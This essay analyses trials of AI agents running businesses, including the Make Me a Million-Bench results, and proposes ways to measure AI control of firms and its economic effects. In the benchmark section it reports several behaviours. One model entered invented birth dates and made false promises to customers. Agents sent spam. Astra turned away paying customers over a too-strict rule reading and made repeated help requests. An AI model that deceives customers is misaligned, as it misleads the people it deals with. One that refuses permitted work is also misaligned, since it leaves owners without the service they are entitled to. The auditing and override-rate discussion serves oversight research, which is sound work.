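The largest trial so far, Make Me a Million-Bench, began on 30 November 2026. Andon Labs ran it on Pion, software it developed to operate its own shops and began offering to outsiders in September. Pion gives an agent lasting access to email, a phone, a bank account and a web browser. Three models each started five businesses with $1,000 per business, and no person was allowed to help. Faisal reports that the models couldn't contact strangers to sell to them, had to offer easy refunds and deliver within 24 hours, and couldn't sell anything a customer could get by asking a chatbot.

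All 15 businesses lost money. Andon Labs lists the result of each one, and these match the averages that Faisal reports:

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business | Smallest and largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 | $18 and $254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 | $95 and $503 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 | $130 and $311 |

Astra came first without selling anything, because the models were ranked by profit and none made any. A model that left its $1,000 in the bank would have beaten all 15 businesses. Most of a new company's costs come before its revenue, so over 77 hours almost any serious attempt to build one lowers the score. Fable spent about $1,711 to make 11 sales, or $156 per sale, while the average sale brought in $63. Its funeral programme business had the highest revenue of any business, $338 from two sales, but also the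 largest loss.

Astra concluded that doing nothing would be most profitable. 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026) reports Andon Labs' view that Astra based this conclusion more on pessimism than on data. The pessimism was justified over 77 hours, and an owner may want a manager who doesn't spend money on bad ideas. But Astra also turned away paying customers because it read the 24-hour delivery rule too strictly. It asked for human help 21 times and refused to accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf. An owner who wanted a growing company would probably have learned more from Fable's losses than from Astra's.

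All 12 sales came from Google Ads. Fable turned 1.7% of clicks into purchases, while Faisal puts the typical rate for human-run businesses at about 4%. If Fable had sold at the human rate without spending any more, it would have come close to breaking even:

at 1.7%: $698 − $1,711 = −$1,013, or about −$203 per business

at 4%: $698 × 4 ÷ 1.7 − $1,711 ≈ −$69, or about −$14 per business

It would then have come first. At 4%, Fable's roughly 650 clicks would have produced about 26 sales, so bad luck alone probably doesn't explain why it made only 11. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because Fable's websites were a few days old, and a new site without reviews or a known name would probably sell less than a typical one whoever ran it.

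The gap of about $54 between Fable's and Neon's average losses could easily be due to chance, since each model ran only five businesses and the funeral programmes alone account for half of Fable's total loss. The difference in sales is less likely to be due to chance. The models also behaved differently. Neon twice entered invented birth dates on sign-up forms, while Fable refused to give a false one. Neon also promised customers things it didn't have.

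The reported losses exclude the cost of running the models, which Andon Labs hasn't published, so the true losses were larger. If computing cost about $400 per business, as it did per agent in Bottleneck Labs' second trial, Fable's average loss would have been roughly $600. Andon Labs concludes that the best models can't yet run a profitable business on their own but are getting close.

### Why so many of them failed

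The agents could write software, hire a barista or produce a funeral programme, but most of these businesses had too few customers. This was partly because the agents misjudged what people wanted, as with a gift shop full of things nobody needed. It was also partly because many websites block automated visitors, which is sensible in general but makes it hard for an honest AI to advertise. Agents that couldn't advertise normally then sent spam, which probably made people even less willing to deal with them.

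Forgetfulness caused many of the everyday mistakes. Mona reordered supplies it already had, Luna forgot its own policy and Vendo lost track of what it had bought. Better memory or more careful record-keeping would help. For example, an ordinary stock-control program would have kept count of Mona's napkins. Forgetfulness seems easier to fix than a lack of commercial judgement.

Some failures are weak evidence of how well AI can manage a company. In the first Bottleneck Labs trial, the agent tried to pay for the testers with a virtual card but couldn't get the security code because the card provider's system was broken. Bottleneck Labs admits that it hadn't tested this properly. A human founder would have used another card. An established company could give its AI manager working accounts, so these problems should matter less in a company like the ones Skyfall buys than in a new business.

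Rent and wages were another problem. An AI manager saves the cost of a human manager, but a shop with a few customers a day may not be able to afford either kind of manager. If a café spends $50 a day on computing for its AI manager, that is 10 cents per customer with 500 customers, but $5 with ten, about the price of a coffee. The vending machines made a profit partly because they had few other costs.

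### Limits of the trials

The online trials lasted between one and just over three days and gave each business no more than $1,000, so they mostly tested how quickly an AI could find its first customers. A good manager's other work, such as keeping staff, winning repeat business and surviving a bad winter, takes months to show results. The gift shop and the café have been open long enough to test some of this, but they are only two businesses.

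Both also attract attention because an AI runs them. Curious visitors increased the café's early sales, so the later decline in sales looks worse than it would have if the café had opened quietly. Publicity can also hurt, since some people visit an AI-run shop mainly to trick the AI. A chain that didn't advertise its AI manager would have neither kind of visitor.

None of the trials gave a matched team of people the same money, rules and deadline, so neither a loss nor Skyfall's growth shows whether the AI managed better or worse than people would have. Petersson suggests that companies let an AI run a "shadow copy" of the business alongside the real one to see where the AI fails. That would be cheap and safe, but customers would never see the AI's prices, so the company would have to guess what effect they would have had. ZenML reports that Andon Labs has a similar method, which copies a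 real business into a simulation. This makes trials repeatable, but the customers are simulated too.

The trials also don't test the main reasons for expecting AI-run firms to outgrow others. Patel's argument depends on thousands of copies sharing what they learn, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's argument depends on a headquarters coordinating many branches. Andon Labs has one café and one gift shop, and Skyfall has three businesses with different customers. A chain of 1,000 cafés could test 1,000 menus in a week and use what worked in every branch, while Mona can try only one menu at a time on fewer than ten customers a day. But someone would have to fund the other cafés first, and few investors are likely to do that while the existing one is losing money.

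## How to tell an AI-run firm from a human-run one, and measure what the AI adds

If someone did pay for a thousand AI-run cafés, their profits alone would be weak evidence of whether AI manages companies better than people do. The managers of rival chains might be following an AI's advice on everything, or the AI-run cafés might be on busier streets. Researchers have to find out whether a person or an AI makes each firm's decisions, and then how much that affects its returns.

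### Who makes the decisions

The best evidence would be a record of every consequential decision, including who proposed it, what they knew at the time, who approved it and what happened afterwards. Few companies keep anything so complete. *MiniCorp* (Zeng, Dai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Spirit Airlines, whose emails, messages and operating records Google won in a bankruptcy auction with a $10 million offer. Archives like these often leave out the circumstances of a decision, and they can't show what would have happened if someone had decided differently. Zeng and colleagues built a simulated online retailer run by AI agents that stores both the decisions and the information behind them. Researchers can also return to an earlier moment and try another decision, as they can in Business Arena.

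Nobody can rerun a real firm's history, but an AI manager could keep the rest of the record with almost no extra effort, because it already works in writing. Outsiders will rarely see that record, so they will also need less precise evidence.

| Indicator | How to measure it | What an AI-run firm should show | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of consequential decisions that AI originates | Record who first proposed each decision, and how much money it involved | Well over half, including large decisions | A person who picks one of three options seems to decide, although the AI chose the options |
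| Override rate | Count the AI's decisions that people reverse or change | A few per cent or less | A careless manager and a careful one who agrees produce the same rate |
| Time from information to decision | Time the response to events such as a supplier's price rise | Minutes, at any hour | Simple pricing software is just as fast |
| Revenue and managers per employee | Use accounts and payroll records | High revenue and very few managers | The firm may use contractors, or sell a product that needs few staff |
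| Computing cost as a share of operating cost | Add up bills for AI and cloud services, at list prices | A higher share than in similar firms | The computing may power the product, and the share falls as AI gets cheaper |
| Speed of opening copies of the business | Count the days from decision to first sale, and compare the new branch's return with the original's | Fast copying with little loss of performance | Human-run franchises also copy well, and permits delay everyone |
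| Similar behaviour among firms using the same model | Compare prices and orders before and after the developer updates the model | Users of the model change together, and other firms don't | A rise in costs also moves prices together |

The share of decisions that AI originates and the override rate matter most, because they measure control directly. The other indicators are circumstantial, so a firm may score highly on one of them for ordinary reasons, but probably not on all of them.

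Economists already study who makes decisions in human-run firms. An early version of *Does Management Matter?*, a study of Indian textile companies, found that owners left more decisions to their middle managers once the owners were getting better information. Owners might hand decisions to an AI in the same gradual way, so measuring the indicators every year is more useful than testing once.

### Why headcount and signatures mislead

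Headcount is the easiest indicator to find and one of the least reliable. In *AI-Native Firms*, Kim and Koning (2026) compared startups built around AI with others of the same age in the same industry. The AI-native startups had 25% fewer people, a roughly 15% lower share of managers, and hierarchies that were half a level flatter.

These differences are too small to suggest that AI has replaced managers. If an ordinary startup has 40 employees and eight of them are managers, the AI-native equivalent has 30 employees and about five managers. Kim and Koning also find that putting AI into the product is a primary way these firms stay small. A company that sells automatic translation needs few translators, but its founders may still make every pricing and hiring decision themselves.

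Spending on computing alone doesn't show whether an AI runs a firm. Walker (2026), in *Startups Grow Faster With Fewer Employees Than Ever*, reports that AI-native startups spend as much as before or more, because money once spent on payroll now goes to AI usage fees. The fees for an AI that answers customers and for one that sets the firm's strategy appear on the same bill. An investigator could separate them only if the firm records what each AI agent does.

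Signatures can mislead people into thinking that a human is in charge. Under Skyfall's original plan, as PYMNTS reported it, people would handle only the paperwork, so an official who checked the sale contract, the bank account and the tax return would find a person's name on all three. To find out who ran the business, a regulator would need to see the decision record or ask the person who signed to explain a few decisions in detail.

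### An invented lamp shop

Suppose an online lamp shop has 14 employees and sells $12 million of lamps a year, or about $857,000 per employee. Its founder, who is also its only manager, holds the title of chief executive and signs every contract. Computing makes up 5% of the shop's operating costs. When a supplier changes a price, the shop typically responds within six minutes, even at night. It opened a German branch in 12 days. On the day the developer of its AI model released an update, the shop's discounts changed in the same way as those of three competitors that use the same model.

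This evidence suggests an AI-run firm, but it is also consistent with a busy founder who has good software. The decision record is more informative. The AI originated 460 of last year's 500 consequential decisions, or 92%. The founder changed nine of those 460, an override rate of 2%.

Most of the 500 decisions were about prices, though, and many involved little money. The AI originated 15 of the 20 decisions that committed more than $50,000 each, and the founder changed one of those 15. She proposed the other five herself, including a bank loan and a warehouse lease. So 70% of the largest decisions went ahead as the AI had made them, which is lower than 92% but still a clear majority.

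According to the same record, she usually took nine seconds to approve a four-page proposal. To find out whether she was reading them, an auditor could get her permission to slip 20 bad proposals into the queue over several months, such as an order for ten years' supply of lampshades, and block any that she approved. If she approved 17 of them, her override rate is only 2% because she isn't checking. Catching 17 would mean that she was paying attention and usually agreed with the proposals, so she would still have real control.

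Suppose she approved 17. The shop is then AI-run for most purposes, though its founder still decides about borrowing and premises. A one-word label would lose that distinction, so researchers would do better to record the share of decisions the AI makes separately for prices, hiring, strategy and capital spending.

### Why comparing profits misleads

Once researchers know which firms are AI-run, they can compare those firms' profits with everyone else's. Similar comparisons already exist for firms that use AI. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) finds that outside the technology sector, large American companies with the deepest use of AI had profit margins 12.6 percentage points higher than those with little or none. Companies in the early stages of adoption had margins 2 to 3 points lower.

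It would be a mistake to conclude that AI added 12.6 points, because well-run firms may adopt AI first. Suppose 100 good firms earn 14% and 100 weak ones earn 6%. Sixty of the good firms and 20 of the weak ones put an AI in charge, and it makes no difference to any of them. The AI-run firms still earn more on average:

AI-run: (60 × 14% + 20 × 6%) ÷ 80 = 12%

human-run: (40 × 14% + 80 × 6%) ÷ 120 ≈ 8.7%

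An investor would see a management premium of 3.3 points even though there was none. Comparing firms only within the same sector and year doesn't solve this, because some firms in every sector are better run than others.

Failed firms also disappear from the data. If 100 AI-run firms start with equal capital, and ten lose everything while the other 90 earn 15%, a survey of the firms still trading will show a return of 15%, but someone who invested equally in all 100 will have earned 3.5%.

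A manager can also raise returns by taking more risk. Schoar, Yeung and Zuo (2020), in *The Effect of Managers on Systematic Risk*, followed top managers from firm to firm and found that those associated with higher stock returns also tended to bring more systematic risk, which comes from movements in the whole market and which investors can't avoid by spreading their money. If the market returns 6 points more than a safe investment, and AI-run firms swing one and a half times as much as the market, investors should expect those firms to return 3 points more than the market as payment for the risk. An AI that earned only those 3 extra points would have shown no skill. In the car company game, GPT-4o's good figures likewise lasted only until the slump.

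Finally, published profits may leave out part of the AI's cost. A developer that wants publicity might give its first customers free computing and weeks of free engineering work to set up the system. In the earlier example of a firm with $10 million of capital, free computing would make a 4-point premium look like 5 points.

### Assigning managers by lottery

Random assignment removes the first of these problems, because a lottery gives good and weak firms the same chance of getting the new manager. The clearest example is *Do Management Interventions Last?* (Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues, 2018), a study of textile companies near Mumbai. Consultants spent a month in each experimental plant, both treatment and control, and recommended improvements from a list of 38 standard practices, such as analysing defects daily and tracking yarn stocks. They then spent another four months in the treatment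 plants helping to carry out the recommendations.

The treatment plants adopted 38 percentage points more of the practices than before, while the control plants, which received only the recommendations, adopted 12 points more. Compared with the control group, the treatment plants' output rose by 9.4% and their productivity (output relative to all inputs) by 16.6%. Bloom and colleagues estimate that this was worth $325,000 a year per plant, which roughly doubled profits. The firms averaged $8.5 million of assets and between one and two plants each, so the gain is about 6 percentage points of return on assets.

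This is good evidence that management alone can make a large difference, and it gives a rough benchmark for a big management premium. But the plants had been badly run. Before the trial, 93% of the treatment plants recorded defects, and none had a standard system for acting on them. An AI that took over a well-run factory would find fewer easy improvements. The firms also volunteered, and only 17 of the 66 that the consultants approached took part, according to the Innovation Growth Lab, a research organisation that keeps a database of such trials.

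With 17 firms, a few lucky ones could have produced the whole result, so the researchers also used permutation tests, which check how often random assignment alone would produce a gap as large as the one observed. There are 12,376 ways to choose 11 treatment firms out of 17. If only a handful of those choices would produce such a gap, luck is an unlikely explanation.

When the researchers returned in 2017, the treatment plants had dropped about half of their new practices, often because the plant manager had left or the directors were too busy. But the control plants had dropped some practices too, so the gap was still about 20 points. The treatment firms had also copied the practices to their other plants, but few practices had spread to other firms. An AI manager wouldn't resign or get too busy, though its developer might discontinue it.

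The study also offers evidence on whether better management makes firms grow. Bloom, Eifert and colleagues report in *Does Management Matter?* that the treatment firms opened more plants within three years. A 2010 draft by the same group explains why competition had not driven the badly run firms out of business before the trial. Owners feared that managers from outside the family would steal, for instance by buying yarn from friends at inflated prices, so they put a male relative in charge of every plant. The number of men in the family predicted a firm's size better than anything else, and the best-managed firm had only one plant because its founder had no brothers or sons. An AI manager that the owner trusted would remove the main limit on such a firm's growth, which is roughly what Patel expects from copying, but an AI that invents purchases would not earn that trust.

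### Advice that helped some owners and hurt others

Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, tested AI advice on 640 owners of small businesses in Kenya, such as fast-food stalls, poultry farms and internet cafés. Half, chosen by lottery, could ask a GPT-4 adviser anything over WhatsApp, and it replied to each question with three to five practical suggestions. The others received business training guides, which served as a placebo because earlier research had shown that hardly anyone uses them. Only one of the 640 owners later mentioned the guide when describing changes to the business.

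The researchers surveyed the owners three times before the trial and four times afterwards, and 97% completed all four later surveys. They also registered in advance how they would measure performance and their plan to analyze strong and weak businesses separately. Without such a commitment, a researcher can keep dividing the sample until some group shows an effect.

On average, the advice had no detectable effect on revenue and profit. But the published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports that owners whose businesses had been doing badly did nearly 10% worse because of the AI, while those who had been doing well may have gained more than 15%. The two groups had asked similar questions and received similar advice, but they used it differently. Weak performers tended to follow generic suggestions to cut prices and advertise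 more, while strong performers picked out ideas that suited their business, such as a way to get power during blackouts or a new detergent for a car wash.

People ran these businesses with AI assistance, and GPT-4 is now far out of date. Still, the result complicates measuring what an AI adds by studying firms that use it for advice, because part of the effect comes from the owner. An AI in charge would choose among its own suggestions. Weak firms would gain most from handing over control if it chose like the strong performers, but if it chose like the weak ones, a good human manager with an AI adviser would easily beat it.

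### Newer trials of AI in firms

*Mapping AI into Production* reports a more recent field experiment with 515 fast-growing startups. Firms in the treatment group learned how other firms had reorganised their work around AI. Compared with the control group, they found 44% more uses for AI, especially in strategy and product development, and earned 1.9 times as much revenue. Most of the revenue gain went to the top tenth of firms.

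The treated startups also wanted 39.5% less outside capital, although they were growing faster. This complicates the argument that AI's success will draw in investment, because the firms that use AI best may need less of it, even if AI developers need more. But the human founders still decided what to do with the AI, and faster revenue growth does not necessarily mean higher profit.

In another trial, people supervised an AI that did most of the work. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) describes an experiment with 647 customer service workers at Alibaba. For 17 days in August 2024, the treatment group supervised an AI agent in the chats it could handle and dealt with the rest themselves, while the control group handled every chat. Workers' pay for chats suited to the AI depended on volume whether or not the AI handled them, so they had little financial reason to keep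 work away from it.

The trial collected plenty of data in 17 days because it covered 680,676 chats, about a thousand per worker. A chief executive may make only 20 large decisions a year, and the results of each may take two years to appear. A trial of AI chief executives therefore needs many firms to collect enough data.

### Managers who move between firms

Researchers can also learn about managers without a lottery by following them from one firm to another. Bertrand and Schoar (2003), in *Managing with Style*, tracked about 500 top executives who had each spent at least three years in each of two or more large American firms between 1969 and 1999. If a firm does better than its own usual level while a certain executive is there, and so does the next firm she joins, she is more likely to be the cause. Their method divides a firm's return in a given year into parts:

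return = effect of the year + effect of the firm + effect of its size + effect of the manager + chance

Suppose firm A usually earns a 9% return and firm B 5%. An executive joins A, which then earns 12%, and later moves to B, which then earns 8%. Her effect is 3 percentage points in both cases, even though B under her management earns less than A did without her. Comparing only the two firms' returns would miss her effect.

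Bertrand and Schoar found that an executive at the top quarter of the range raised a firm's return on assets by about 3 percentage points, and one at the bottom quarter lowered it by about as much. An AI that raised returns by 3 points would therefore resemble a good human executive, and replacing a poor executive with it might add 6 points.

But companies choose their executives. A board that has already decided to buy other firms may hire someone known for acquisitions, who then gets credit for the board's decision. Bertrand and Schoar tested this by treating each executive as if she had joined her second firm three years earlier than she did. If the changes had already been under way, her apparent effect should have shown up in those years too, but it mostly vanished. This makes it more likely that the executives caused the changes. However, a board might have planned the changes and waited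 for its new chief executive before acting, and the test can't rule that out. Bertrand and Schoar also say that they can't estimate a causal effect, because firms don't choose top executives at random.

Comparing each firm's performance under different managers would be a good way to measure what an AI manager adds. A human executive runs perhaps two or three large firms in a career, so chance has a large influence on her estimated effect. One AI model could run 500 firms at the same time, and some of them would later switch to another model or back to a person. Researchers would have to watch for firms that dismiss an AI after a bad year, because bad luck rarely lasts and the next manager would seem better even if it was no more capable.

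### Before and after a takeover

Researchers could also measure what the AI adds when a company such as Skyfall buys firms and puts an AI in charge of them. The first business Skyfall bought more than doubled its monthly revenue, but researchers can't tell from that figure how much of the growth was due to the AI. To find out, they would have to compare the changes at acquired firms with those at similar firms that nobody bought.

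The choice of comparison firms matters a great deal, because any new owner may replace bad suppliers, raise prices or simply work harder than a founder who had lost interest. Suppose online shops that earned 8% a year fall into three groups with these later results:

| Group | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought, with an AI put in charge | 8% | 13% | 5 points |
| Bought, with a new human manager | 8% | 12% | 4 points |
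| Not sold | 8% | 9% | 1 point |

The AI seems to add 4 points when the shops it runs are compared with shops that stayed with their owners, but it adds only 1 when they are compared with shops that also got a new owner and manager. The second comparison is the right one for an investor deciding whether to put an AI or a person in charge of a shop she is about to buy.

Researchers should also match firms on several years of accounts from before the sale, because if a buyer picks shops after an unusually bad year, most will improve anyway. They should wait more than a year before judging the results, because reorganising a business costs money. That expense may partly explain the lower margins of large companies in the early stages of AI adoption.

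Even close matching can miss things the buyer knew, such as a founder's plan to launch a better product. Random assignment is more convincing, and a company that buys firms could easily do it. If it bought 40 shops and picked 20 at random for the AI to run, it would learn far more about what the AI adds than if it chose the 20 that seemed most suitable.

### How many firms a test needs

Forty shops would be enough only if the AI made an enormous difference. Returns vary so much between firms that a modest premium easily disappears among them. The number of firms needed in each group is:

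firms per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation ÷ premium)²

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, meaning that a worthless AI would seem to make a difference in only one test out of 20. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, so it would detect a real premium of the stated size four times out of five. If returns have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across firms, the formula gives:

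2-point premium: 2 × 7.85 × (20 ÷ 2)² = 1,570 firms per group

10-point premium: 2 × 7.85 × (20 ÷ 10)² ≈ 63 firms per group

Detecting a premium one fifth as large takes 25 times as many firms. The investor in the earlier example needed only 200 firms of each kind to detect a 2-point premium, but her firms' returns varied half as much, and she would have missed a real premium of that size almost half the time.

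A test with five businesses per model, as in Make Me a Million-Bench, could reliably detect only a gap of more than 35 points between two models. The buyer who tossed a coin could detect a gap of about 18 points with 20 shops in each group.

The true premium may well be smaller than 2 points. *AI Survey Appendix*, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, reports that finance chiefs estimated the average gain in labour productivity from AI at 1.8% in 2025 and expected 3.0% in 2026. For a firm with $10 million of capital and a payroll of $3 million, 1.8% of payroll is about $54,000, or about half a percentage point of return on capital. Detecting a difference that small would take about 25,000 firms in each group. These firms mostly use AI as an assistant, so the figure is weak evidence of what an AI in charge could add, but it is a reason not to expect an obvious result.

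The Kenyan trial would probably have missed a 2-point premium too. With a standard deviation of 20 points, that premium is 0.1 standard deviations. Otis and colleagues' main estimate of the average effect had a 95% confidence interval from −0.06 to 0.16 standard deviations, which includes both zero and 0.1, so the advice could have had no effect or one well worth having.

Researchers can manage with fewer firms if they measure each one repeatedly. Averaging several years after the change smooths out luck, and earlier years show which firms were already doing well. Suppose they have three years of accounts from before the change and four from afterwards, and a firm's returns in any two years have a correlation of 0.5. The share of the original variance that is left is:

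(1 + 3 × 0.5) ÷ 4 − 3 × 0.5² ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.5) = 0.625 − 0.375 = 0.25

The test then needs a quarter as many firms, or about 390 per group for a 2-point premium. The Indian study needed far fewer because the effect was large and the study measured weekly output, which varies less than profit.

An average also doesn't show how the gains are spread across firms. If one firm in 20 gains 40 points from an AI manager and the rest gain nothing, the average premium is 2 points. A fund with equal stakes in all 20 would gain those 2 points, but the owner of a typical firm would have given up control for nothing. A trial should therefore report the median as well.

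### A trial that would convince a sceptic

A convincing trial could use 900 established cafés, each in a different town, whose owners have kept at least three years of accounts. The owners would agree in advance to let a lottery assign their cafés to one of two groups. An AI would make the consequential decisions in 450 cafés, while a human manager advised by the same AI would make them in the other 450. If the developer released a better model, both groups would get it on the same day.

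None of the simulations compared these two kinds of manager. The trial needs at least 390 cafés per group to detect a 2-point premium, and about 60 extra per group allow for some missing accounts.

Owners might agree to a trial more readily if every café started with a human manager and switched to the AI at a random date. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) includes this "stepped wedge" among several designs for trials of AI-assisted decisions. But the last cafés to switch would provide little evidence about the AI's long-term effects. A crossover, in which each café has both kinds of manager in turn, would work badly here because the second manager would inherit the first one's staff, lease and reputation. Assigning single decisions at random, with the AI setting the price of coffee and a person the price of cake, would test pricing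 skill but not whether either could run a café.

The four-year trial would need several safeguards:

- The researchers would publish their method of analysis before the lottery, and the developer would have no say in which cafés took part.
- The AI would pay list price for computing, and the accounts would include engineers' time, fines and refunds.
- A café that went bankrupt would stay in the results with its losses.
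- A café would count in the group that the lottery had put it in, even if the owner later took back control. Otherwise the AI's worst results would disappear whenever an owner lost patience.
- Auditors would record the override rate and slip in bad proposals, as at the lamp shop, to check that the human managers were really making the decisions.
- At the end, valuers who didn't know who had run each café would estimate what it would sell for. A manager can raise profits for a while by neglecting the coffee machines or exhausting the staff.

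To recruit enough owners, a sponsor could promise to cover losses of up to $20,000 a year in each AI-run café. At worst, this would cost $36 million over four years, about as much as Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure every eight hours in the third quarter of 2026. Expense is therefore a poor reason not to run such a trial. Delay is a better reason, because the AI would improve so much in four years that a negative result might be out of date. Publishing results every year would help, as long as the researchers decided beforehand how strong the early evidence had to be before they announced a winner.

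If the AI-run cafés earned 2 points more and the confidence interval excluded zero, that would be strong evidence that AI can manage an ordinary business at least as well as a person with the same software. The result might not hold in a recession, if the four years hadn't included one, or in other industries, such as car manufacturing, which would need their own trials.

Each café should also be in a different town. If an AI-run café took $10,000 of profit from a human-run one across the street, the difference between them would grow by $20,000 even though their combined profit hadn't changed. But a trial with one AI-run café per town can't show what happens when competing cafés use the same AI. To test that, the researchers could offer the AI to every café in another 100 randomly chosen towns. If coffee became cheaper there and the cafés' returns fell back to normal, customers would have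 received the premium, as they did in the town of bakeries. If one café in each town outperformed the others and they closed, the premium would have helped to concentrate the market.

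## What would show that economic control is concentrating

A trial in 100 towns could show whether AI-run cafés drive their neighbours out of business. But the last two steps of the argument, that AI-run firms would grow at the expense of others and that control would pass to few hands, are about the whole economy. If both happened, tax records, business censuses and national accounts should eventually show it. However, large American firms had been gaining ground for a century before an AI ran any company, so a further rise in concentration wouldn't by itself show that AI was the cause.

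### A century of larger firms

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has published statistics on companies by size since 1918. *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration* (Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann, 2024) uses them to estimate the largest corporations' share of assets and sales. The largest 0.1% of corporations held 47% of all corporate assets in 1931 and 88% in 2018. The largest 1% made 60% of all corporate sales in 1959 and 80% in 2018.

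Manufacturing and mining became more concentrated mostly before the 1970s, while services, retail and wholesale did so mostly afterwards. In retail and wholesale trade, the share of assets held by the top 1% of corporations rose from 44% in the 1950s to 86% in the 2010s.

These percentages are hard to compare over time because the number of corporations grew from 463,000 in 1930 to 5.8 million in 2010, so the top 0.1% grew from about 460 companies to about 5,800. Kwon and colleagues therefore also measured the top 1%'s share of the top 10%'s assets, which many tiny new firms should hardly affect, and it rose in much the same way. But 5,800 companies is a large group, so its rising share of assets doesn't by itself show that a few companies control the economy.

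Economists have blamed rising concentration on technology that favours large firms, weak antitrust enforcement, demographic change and low interest rates. Kwon and colleagues argue that a full explanation has to fit the whole century and account for why the timing differed between industries. They also find no long-term trend in corporate profits as a share of sales, so it isn't clear that customers paid more as companies grew.

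On average, the top 0.1% of companies gained about half a percentage point of all assets a year, so a similar gain in the 2030s could be explained without AI. Asset shares will also become less informative, because the top 0.1% can gain at most 12 more points, while sales shares have more room to rise.

National concentration can also rise while customers get more choice. Suppose two shops split a town's sales equally, which gives a local HHI of 5,000. If a national AI-run chain opens a branch there and each of the three shops then has a third of sales, the local HHI falls to 3,333, even though the chain's share of the national market has grown.

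### Why workers' share of income fell

As firms grew, workers received a smaller share of what they produced. Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020) studied this in *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms*, using US census data on firms in six sectors from 1982 to 2012. In manufacturing, payroll fell by 16 percentage points as a share of value added (a firm's sales minus the materials and energy it buys).

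The labour share can fall even if every firm keeps paying out the same fraction of its value added in wages. Suppose one firm pays out 70% and another, more productive one pays out 40%. If they produce equal value added, their combined labour share is 55%. If the more productive firm grows to produce three-quarters of the total, the combined share falls to 47.5%.

Autor and colleagues separated this effect from three others:

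change in labour share = change within surviving firms + shift between surviving firms + effect of closures + effect of new firms

−16.07 = −2.93 − 13.15 − 5.14 + 5.15

Most of the fall in the labour share came from production shifting to firms with low labour shares, which the researchers call superstar firms. The fall was also largest in the industries that became most concentrated. For each additional 10 percentage points that the four largest firms gained in their share of an industry's sales over five years, the industry's labour share typically fell by about 1.5 points more.

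Other economists attribute the fall in the labour share to cheaper machinery, Chinese imports, weaker unions or lax antitrust enforcement. Autor and colleagues reply that the share also fell in industries with little foreign trade, such as retail, and in countries with very different unions. Europe had similar trends, although its regulators have been tougher on large firms. The industries that were becoming more concentrated also had faster productivity growth, which would be odd if their leading firms were merely avoiding competition. But these are correlations, and several causes may have contributed.

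The same calculation could help detect AI-run firms. New firms have usually paid out a larger share of their value added in wages than established firms, so their entry raised the labour share by 5 points over those 30 years. If a large share of new firms were run by AI and had hardly any staff, that effect should shrink and then turn negative. If owners instead put AI in charge of existing firms and dismissed the managers, the labour share would fall within surviving firms.

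Another clue could be how many industries large firms operate in. In 1982, the largest firm in a typical industry also operated in 13 others, but by 2012 the number had fallen below nine. Hadfield and Koh think AI could bring back large firms that operate in many industries. A reversal of this decline would fit their view better than another small rise in concentration would.

### What computers did to shops

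Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think information technology helped large firms grow and that AI will help them even more. Much of their evidence is from retail. In 1987, Walmart began linking its stores by satellite to its headquarters in Bentonville, where managers came to decide what each store stocked. The four largest retailers' share of US retail sales has risen from less than 15% in the 1970s to more than 40%. Retailers with fewer than 100 employees took more than half of retail spending in 1982 but only about a quarter by 2017.

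Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also cite research on many industries, which finds that firms that invest more in information technology grow larger, mainly in sales rather than staff. Large software investments also tend to come before gains in market share. This order suggests that the software contributes to the gains, but a firm that already plans to expand may buy the software first.

The evidence supports the idea that better information favours a strong headquarters. It doesn't show that a firm gains by putting an AI in charge of its headquarters, because people ran all these firms. If anything, Walmart's rise is an example of how much human managers can achieve with good software.

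Human-run investment firms have also been buying up small businesses for years, much as Skyfall plans to do with AI. Private equity firms' purchases of businesses to add to companies they already owned rose from 43% of all buyouts in 2002 to almost 72% in 2020. These deals now include opticians and car washes. If AI-run firms start buying car washes too, researchers will have to show that the AI-run firms buy more of them, or run them better, than private equity firms would have.

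### Firms that hired AI specialists

The best-known study of AI and concentration, *Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation* (Babina, Fedyk and colleagues, 2024), covers 2010 to 2018, before chatbots were widely used. It used the job histories of 535 million people and 180 million job advertisements to estimate how many AI specialists American companies employed, then compared changes at listed companies outside the technology sector. A rise of one standard deviation in a company's share of AI workers was associated with additional growth of about 19.5% in sales, 18.1% in employment and 22.3% in market value. The link was much stronger among companies that started out large.

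Babina and colleagues checked in two ways whether companies were hiring AI specialists because they were already growing and could afford them. The companies that later invested in AI had not been growing unusually fast beforehand. Companies that had long hired from universities with strong AI research could recruit AI graduates more easily whatever their prospects, and they also grew faster.

But the companies didn't become more efficient. Their costs rose about as much as their sales, and sales per worker hardly changed. They grew mainly by introducing new products. Large firms can therefore use AI to outgrow their competitors without earning a management premium, and an investor who saw only their growth might overestimate how much AI had improved their management.

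Across 275 industries, one standard deviation more AI hiring was associated with a rise of about 120 points in the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), a measure of market concentration, and 1.4 percentage points in the leading firm's market share. Both estimates are only weakly statistically significant. Babina and colleagues caution that industries that invested in AI may have differed in other ways.

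A draft paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco repeats the comparison with newer data and gets a different result. Firooz, Leduc and Liu (2026), in *Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?*, measure AI investment by the share of job advertisements that ask for AI skills. The table shows what changed in industries where that share rose by one standard deviation more:

| Change in the industry | 2010–2018 | 2019–2025 |
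|---|---|---|
| Leading firm's share of sales | 8.1 points higher | 0.1 points higher |
| HHI | about 30% higher | about 0.6% higher |
| Markup (price relative to cost) | about 5% higher | about 4% higher |

The recent HHI figure has a margin of error of roughly 8% either way, so the earlier relationship has clearly weakened. It is less certain how strong that relationship was originally, because the two papers' estimates of the leading firm's share in 2010–2018 differ by a factor of almost six.

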